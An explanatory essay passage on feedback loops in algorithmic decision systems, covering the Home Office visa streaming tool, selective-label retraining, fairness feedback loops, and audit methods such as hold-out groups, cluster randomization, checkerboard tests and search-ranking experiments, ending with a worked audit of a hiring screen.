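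It is also unproven how far the ratings changed officers' decisions. In January and February 2017, Croydon refused 51% of visit visa applications rated red, 19% of those rated amber and 4% of those rated green. In 2019, the refusal rates for African visitors were 45% for red and 0.5% for green. The UK Human Rights Blog article slightly exaggerates the contrast by comparing Croydon's red figure from 2017 with the African green figure from 2019. Such gaps would exist even if officers ignored the ratings, as long as the tool had some ability to identify weak applications. Measuring the tool's influence would require knowing what officers would have decided without seeing the ratings.

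The ratings appear to have affected decisions. Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications a day but only 25 red ones, which allowed roughly 6 minutes for each green application and 17 for each red one. An officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, but not to refuse it. When inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. Bolt warned in 2017 that the tool risked becoming a "de facto decision-making tool", though the claimants later cited his report as saying that it had become one. By the later inspection, staff in every office visited had some concern about overreliance on the tool and a loss of skill in judging risk. This suggests that deference to the tool may have grown, but neither inspection measured it.

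Overall refusal rates did not rise as the tool spread. They were 13.1% in 2015, 13.8% in 2016, 10.9% in 2017 and 11.5% in 2018. This is weak evidence against a loop, because refusals could have become more common for listed nationalities while falling for everyone else. A yearly series by nationality and rating would be much more informative, especially with scores recalculated without past refusals. According to EIN, the Home Office called the tool's replacement an "interim workflow routing solution". The Home Office agreed not to take nationality into account while it redesigned the process.

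### Errors that last because nobody observes them

The Home Office could not learn whether the people it refused would have obeyed the conditions of a visa, because they never received one. An operator with selective labels like these can leave the rejected cases out of its data or fill in an outcome for them. If it counts refusals as adverse events, it assumes the worst outcome for each, so the data will always seem to confirm the decision. Leaving the rejected cases out can also make an error permanent, although it seems safer.

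Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a very small example. Every applicant merits acceptance. A feature x is 1 for 10% of them and −1 for the other 90%. The model has a single parameter θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum B, and it accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0. It estimates the applicant's chance of success as:

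1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

If θ is above 0, the model accepts only the 10% of applicants with x = 1. All of them succeed, so retraining on their records pushes θ up to its maximum, B. If B = 5, the model then gives these applicants a 99.3% chance of success and the other 90% a 0.7% chance. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would instead lower θ to 0, because the many successes with x = −1 would outweigh the rest, and the model would then accept everyone. These two values of θ are as far apart as the model allows, and this can happen without the predictions changing anybody's behavior.

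Every person the operator accepts succeeds, and retraining moves the model's scores for them closer to 100%. Its decisions stay the same, so the new data never corrects the initial mistake. If 18 of 100 applicants in group A and 2 of 100 in group B have x = 1, the impact ratio is 0.11 both before and after retraining. Neither the model's influence on decisions nor its disparity grows, so this case belongs in the first cell of the table.

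The example is extreme because the model has only one parameter and cannot give everyone a high score. Still, the same problem appeared in a more realistic lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. Compared with a lender that used the method Valdrighi and colleagues propose, a lender that trained only on accepted borrowers ended up further from the model it would have reached with complete data. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

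Their method keeps rejected applicants in the data and assumes that each had whichever plausible outcome makes the model's error largest. It limits the plausible outcomes using similar applicants whom the lender accepted. Suppose borrowers just above the threshold repay 60% of the time, and this chance can change by at most 5 percentage points for every 10 points of credit score. An applicant 20 points below the threshold must then have a repayment chance between 50% and 70%. In the simulation, the average width of these ranges for rejected applicants fell to about 8 percentage points.

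The weak point is the assumed limit on how fast the chance can change. A lender that always rejects everyone below a threshold cannot estimate that limit from accepted borrowers alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random, which would also reveal the error in their small example.

### When both grow

When a screen's influence and its disparity grow together, the overall gap between groups grows by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the hiring screen's reach grows from 10% to 39% of decisions, the gap in its own decisions widens from 12 to 20 percentage points, or both. Recruiters still accept both groups at the same rate. The gap across all the employer's decisions starts at 1.2 points, and the table shows what it becomes in each case.

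| Employer's final gap (points) | Screen's gap stays at 12 | Screen's gap widens to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach stays at 10% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Reach grows to 39% | 4.7 | 7.8 |

The growth in reach alone adds 3.5 points and the wider gap alone adds 0.8, but together they add 6.6. A little-used screen with a worsening bias may therefore look harmless in the employer's totals until its use grows.

A single loop can produce both kinds of growth only if the same variable raises the system's influence and worsens its treatment of one group. Records of refusals by nationality or of incidents by area could do this. Managers' trust in a screen usually could not, because it leads them to follow the screen for everyone. It could if they came to accept the screen's rejections of group B while still overruling its rejections of group A. Likewise, a language model's preference for its own text affects groups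 unequally only if some groups use the model more than others.

The loop must also go uncorrected by data that don't depend on the system. Residents' reports limit the error in the urn model, and accepting some applicants at random would limit it in lending. Breaches by people who received visas would do less to correct the Home Office's ratings, because those people had already passed the screening.

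Growing influence and group disparity can occur together even without a shared variable, because each can have its own cause. An employer might use a screen more widely to save money while a rival hires away group B's best applicants. Blocking one causal path would then stop only one trend, whereas it could stop both if they were part of a single loop.

### Feedback that narrows a gap

The same paths can reduce disparity, as in the earlier simulation where recommendations gradually corrected an underestimate of one group's interest. Patrols may also reduce it if they prevent crime. In the Los Angeles trial, reported crime fell by 7.4% at the average level of patrol on algorithm days and by 3.5% on analyst days, although the difference was too uncertain to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols reduce the crimes that victims report, software that learns from those reports will later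 send fewer patrols to the same area. The urn model leaves out this effect because its crime rates never change.

Staff can also use a system's results to correct it. In September 2018, the Home Office reviewed Indian visa applications and found that officers had granted 65% of those with a red rating. It concluded that the criteria for the ratings "could be tighter". But this check works only if officers judge applications independently. If they had followed the ratings, they would have refused nearly all the red applications, and the criteria would have looked accurate.

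A narrower gap can also distort the next model, as with the heart drug discussed earlier. Actuaries Digital gives the example of software that identifies injured workers likely to be off work for a long time, so that an insurer can give them more help. If the help works, a retrained model may stop recommending it, and the gap will return.

Operators can reduce disparity by choosing what a model learns from. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained series of image models in which each learned from its predecessor's output. Accuracy and fairness could decline over successive models even when the original data were unbiased. In one experiment on photographs of faces, where both the images and the labels came from earlier models, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group vanished from the data. Wyllie and colleagues then used quotas to select each model's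 training examples so that every combination of group and label was represented. Disparities were smaller, even though the models still learned from their predecessors. Such quotas require knowing each person's group, and someone has to decide the right proportions.

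## Tests that measure influence directly

To show that a system is increasing its own influence, a test must establish how large the influence is, whether it grows, and whether the system's own decisions cause the growth. Measuring the influence requires comparing similar cases with and without the system. Measuring growth requires repeating that comparison later against the same baseline. Finding the cause requires blocking the suspected path from the system's decisions to its later influence for some randomly chosen people or workplaces and leaving it open for others. Most existing methods do only one or two of these.

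### Hold-out groups

A *hold-out group* is a random sample of cases that the operator handles without the system. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose using one to update medical risk scores. Their main example is ASPRE, which estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers that risk but carries slight risks itself, so doctors prescribe it mainly to women with high scores. If a hospital retrained the score on all its patients, high-risk women would look safer than they are, because many of them took aspirin. Under their proposal, the hospital instead calculates no score for a random group, treats them according to best practice, and fits the next version of the score to their outcomes.

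The same hold-out group can reveal influence even when a calibration check finds no error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. After retraining, the score can settle at 30%. Doctors then give a milder treatment, which makes the actual risk 30%. If similar patients in the hold-out group went untreated, half would have the illness, so the score lowers the risk by 20 percentage points.

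The operator has to withhold the score deliberately. Studying patients who had a score but no treatment isn't enough, because low scores led doctors to leave many of them untreated.

A larger hold-out group gives a more precise estimate but leaves more people without the system. If an employer handles 10,000 applications and interviews about half the applicants, holding out 100 applicants measures the screen's effect on the interview rate to within about 10 percentage points. Holding out 1,000 reduces the margin of error to about 3 points.

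Hold-out groups measure influence relative to what staff would do today without the system's recommendations, which the system may already have changed. Suppose recruiters agree with a screen on 85% of applications when they see its recommendations and on 70% when they don't, a difference of 15 points. After a year, their own judgments have moved closer to its recommendations, and the figures are 90% and 80%. The measured influence has fallen to 10 points, but relative to recruiters who never used the screen, who would still agree with it on 70%, it has risen to 20.

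### Cluster-randomized deployment

An operator can avoid this problem by randomly assigning whole offices, hospitals or towns to use the system or go without it. Each unit, or *cluster*, keeps its own staff and records, so recruiters in offices without the screen never learn which kinds of candidates it tends to select. The comparison also includes any effect that spreads within an office. The Los Angeles trial of patrol software did not keep records separate in this way.

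If the difference between the two sets of offices widens every year, the system's effect is growing, but an influence loop may not be the cause. Recruiters may follow a new tool more as they get used to it, whatever happens to the people it picks. Testing for a loop requires a third set of offices that use the system with the suspected path of influence cut.

Randomizing clusters also provides less information than randomizing individuals, because applications to the same office tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of cases by:

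1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of cases per cluster and r is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With 40 offices, 50 applications at each and a correlation of 0.05, the correction is 3.45, so 2,000 applications provide about as much information as 580 independent ones. Adding offices helps much more than adding applications at each office. The comparison also becomes less reliable if recruiters move between offices or applicants apply to several of them.

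### Before-and-after comparison

It is easier to compare outcomes before and after an operator introduces a system, but this attributes every change between the two measurements to the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital, whose mix of patients may change because of its triage software or because the local population is aging.

A comparison group helps isolate a screen's effect. Suppose the interview rate rises from 30% to 38% at offices that adopt a screen and from 30% to 35% at offices that don't. Subtracting the second change from the first attributes 3 points to the screen instead of 8. This estimate is correct only if both sets of offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if managers adopted the screen because their offices were already growing fast. Timing also matters, because Fybish and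 Susnjak note that the effects of a feedback loop may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

An operator that saved every prediction may be able to learn more from its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the prediction as one more input when modeling the outcome. The method works only if applicants with similar records sometimes received different predictions. That happens if the predictions are partly random, or if they fall into a few categories, so that two nearly identical applicants can be on opposite sides of a cutoff. If the prediction is a smooth function of the applicant's record, the method may be unable to distinguish the effect of the prediction from the effect of the record.

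### The checkerboard test

Drift detectors are programs that detect changes in incoming data, but they don't identify the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for drift that the predictions themselves cause. The operator replaces some or all of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern that switches at regular intervals, like the squares of a checkerboard.

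For example, a lender could approve applicants with above-average incomes and reject the rest, then do the reverse after 1,000 applications, for another 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, each income group should become more common among applicants while the lender is approving it. A recession could also change who applies, but the changes would be unlikely to match the lender's schedule.

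The standard version of the test compares the first 100 and last 100 cases of each period. For each class, such as good and bad borrowers, it calculates how the relative frequency of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tried this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs per setting. Each case came from one of many clusters. When a prediction matched a chosen target, that cluster's later weight changed by a fixed amount, which was the strength of the feedback. The table shows how often the test reported drift in two of the experiments.

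| Strength of feedback | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictions make similar cases rarer (%) | 10 | 4 | 50 | 100 | 94 |
| Only one of two classes responds to predictions (%) | 10 | 10 | 72 | 94 | 96 |

The first column shows false alarms. Across all the experiments, the rate was between 0% and 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but some of the rates are far higher than their 1% statistical threshold would suggest. A high false-alarm rate matters if feedback is rare. Suppose an auditor tests 100 systems, 10 of which have feedback, using a test with a 72% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The test would flag about 7 systems correctly and 9 wrongly.

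The test also has to control most of the decisions. In one experiment, it detected feedback in every run when it handled all the cases. Detection fell to 58% when an ordinary classifier that caused its own feedback handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when the classifier handled half. The classifier had pushed the data into a stable state, which left little further change to detect. An operator therefore has to run the test before a model settles into the kind of stability described in the section on calibration.

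Outside changes made feedback harder to detect if they came more often than the pattern switched. They can also cause false alarms if a group of cases drifts from one square of the pattern to another during a period. Otherwise, the test worked well under sudden and gradual outside changes. ADWIN, a standard detector, was better at detecting feedback when paired with the classifier, but it could not distinguish feedback from outside drift. DDM, another standard detector, missed the feedback every time because it detects rising errors, and feedback can make a model's errors less frequent.

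No dataset with known feedback of this kind existed, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications except at the weakest setting. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent.

Even if the test correctly detected an effect, it would show only that predictions change which cases arrive, not that the model's influence is growing. The test also requires the operator to make decisions it knows to be wrong, which would be hard to defend in lending or hiring.

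### Performative power and display positions

Performative power concerns what an operator could do, so measuring it means testing a change the operator has not made. Hardt and colleagues show how to estimate it from the order in which a platform displays content. They use a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared ads that only just reached the first position with ads that only just missed it. Being first instead of second added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the average click rate in second position.

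The platform could adjust its scores slightly and swap the top two ads for every search at once, so the effect of that change, 0.0048, is a lower bound on its performative power. The true figure could be much larger, because the platform could also move an ad to the bottom of the page or remove it. The estimate also counts only clicks on the ad that was originally first, although a swap changes clicks on the other ad too. A large effect is therefore evidence of power, but an operator may still be powerful if the measured effect is small.

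Applying the result to all searches at once assumes that the ads one person sees do not affect what another person clicks. This is reasonable over a few days. Over several months, the platform may learn from the clicks and change what it shows everyone else. An influence loop could form this way, and a short experiment would not capture it.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of a search result's position in ordinary use of Google and Bing. The Google Shopping case motivated the study. In that case, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

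The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged each results page before the user saw it. For every new search, it randomly chose either the original page or one of six altered versions, and it showed the same version again if the user repeated the search. The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants contributed 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

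| Change to the Google page | Share of clicks lost by the top result (%) |
|---|---|
| Move it down one place | 44 |
| Move it down two places | 63 |
| Add a shopping box | 23 |
| Add ads and a shopping box | 44 |
| Add a shopping box and move it down one place | 53 |
| Add ads and a shopping box and move it down one place | 66 |

Moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. The last four rows are less certain because they come from the 3.2% of searches where Google showed a shopping box. The extension never added content, so the researchers measured these effects by hiding the boxes and ads. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so they may not be typical users. However, the Commission had found a similar effect in the UK when a result moved down two places.

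In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked results by clicks alone could therefore keep almost any order it started with. However, Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there, so Google's order was not arbitrary.

To estimate Google's power over a whole market, an auditor also needs to know its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a thought experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues about a price-comparison site. Suppose 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is among the top two results. If Google can remove 66% of clicks from the first position, and the effect is a fifth smaller at the second, a cautious estimate of the traffic it can redirect is:

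0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a conservative lower bound, but it depends on invented traffic figures and on applying the 66% to all the site's visitors. If the reach were 10%, the same effect would redirect about 4% of the site's search visitors.

### A worked audit of a hiring screen

None of these experiments measured growth and its cause together, but an employer could. Suppose it has 60 offices that each receive about 200 applications a month. Recruiters see the screen's recommendation to interview or reject each applicant, then make the decision. They also get a monthly report on how well recommended hires perform, and an auditor suspects these reports make them defer to the screen more.

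1. **Choose the variable and baseline.** The baseline is the same recruiters without the recommendation. The interview rate would be a poor variable, because the screen could change who gets an interview without changing how many people do. Instead, the software records a recommendation for every application, whether or not the recruiter sees it, and the auditor measures how often decisions match it. Influence is the match rate with the recommendation visible minus the match rate with it hidden. This equals the share of decisions the screen changes, provided that seeing a recommendation never makes a recruiter do the opposite.
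2. **Randomize withdrawal.** For one month, the software hides the recommendation for a random fifth of applications at each office. Decisions match it 80% of the time when it is visible and 70% when it is hidden, so the screen's influence is 10 percentage points.
3. **Block the suspected path.** The employer removes the performance results from the monthly report at 30 randomly chosen offices. Those offices still get a monthly message about the screen, because otherwise the reminder might explain any difference.
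4. **Repeat the estimate after nine months.** Where recruiters still see the results, the match rates are 90% and 70%, for an influence of 20 points. Where they don't, the rates are 83% and 70%, for an influence of 13.
5. **Report group metrics alongside.** The auditor calculates the impact ratio separately for applications with visible and hidden recommendations. Once the employer knows how hires performed, the auditor can also compare error rates, using the hidden fifth to learn about some people the screen would have rejected.

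In this example, influence grew by 10 points where recruiters saw the results and by 3 points where they didn't. Seeing the results therefore accounts for about 7 points of the growth, which makes this an influence loop. The other 3 points could come from another loop, since recruiters may hear about the hires from colleagues, or from growing familiarity with the software. The 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference would be about 3 to 11 points if the offices were otherwise alike, but real offices differ, so the actual interval would be wider.

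The table shows how to interpret other possible results, assuming that the groups are equally qualified. Under that assumption, a low impact ratio reflects a problem with the decisions.

| Conclusion | Influence at start | After nine months, results shown | After nine months, results removed | Impact ratio, recommendation visible | Impact ratio, recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
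| Disparity only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Influence growth only, through the reports | 10 | 20 | 13 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Both | 10 | 20 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Influence growth only, from another cause | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

If the ratio were 0.75 whether or not recruiters saw the recommendation, the screen would not be the immediate cause of the disparity. If the result is "both", the auditor can look for a single loop causing both problems by checking whether the ratio also worsened more at the offices that kept receiving the results.

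The audit covers only jobs where the employer already uses the screen. If the screen handles 40% of the employer's decisions at the start and 60% later, its influence across all decisions rises from 4 points to 12 at the offices that see the results. Randomizing offices cannot show why head office extended the screen, because head office makes that decision once for everyone. The auditor would need several divisions that decide separately, or would have to rely on head office's records of that decision.

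### Costs, interference, delays and access

Withholding a useful system can harm people, especially in medicine. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to withhold it is often worse, because a hold-out group limits the harm to its own members, while an inaccurate score affects everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm can be kept roughly proportional to N^(2/3) for a population of N people, so a population eight times as large would have about four times the total harm, or half as much per person. This supports hold-out groups for scores that need regular updates, but it is a weaker argument for an audit that only measures influence, because the people in the group may gain nothing from the result.

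The main drawback of the hiring audit is the extra time it takes recruiters. If the recommendation saves 10 minutes per application, hiding it for 2,400 applications adds 400 hours of work in each month of measurement. An operator that is still introducing a system can avoid much of this extra work by randomizing which offices get it first. But the comparison ends once every office has the system, so it may miss slow effects.

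Users may also dislike the changes a test makes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that the Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that ended after one week because the results had become noticeably worse. They therefore kept their own changes small, which is partly why their estimates are lower bounds.

Randomizing whole offices doesn't help if the offices affect each other. Suppose two offices would each hire 50 strong applicants without a screen. One adopts a screen that wrongly rejects 10 of them, and all 10 get jobs at the other office. The offices now hire 40 and 60, a difference of 20, although the screen reduced the first office's strong hires by only 10. Randomizing entire towns would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

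Slow effects are harder to detect. The worked audit would probably miss a loop that adds only one point of influence in nine months. Measuring the difference to within one point would take about 15 times as many applications, even if the offices were otherwise alike. Running the test for longer may be easier, but the employer must withhold the performance results from the same offices throughout, and recruiters may learn about them in other ways. Auditors who find no growth should therefore report the smallest growth they could have detected.

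Outsiders can run some of these tests without the operator's cooperation. The search experiment needed only a browser extension and willing users. *Market or Markets?* (2024) used an extension to study Google's share of searches, a measure of reach, among 926 US residents. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on estimating a platform's effects from repeated interactions with its users, without randomizing what those users see.

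These methods work when the system's output appears on a user's own screen. Only the recruiter sees a hiring recommendation, so an outsider can submit test applications but cannot hide the recommendation or learn what the recruiter would have decided without it. A regulator or court that wanted the audit in the worked example would have to require the employer to run it or to give an independent auditor enough control to do so.
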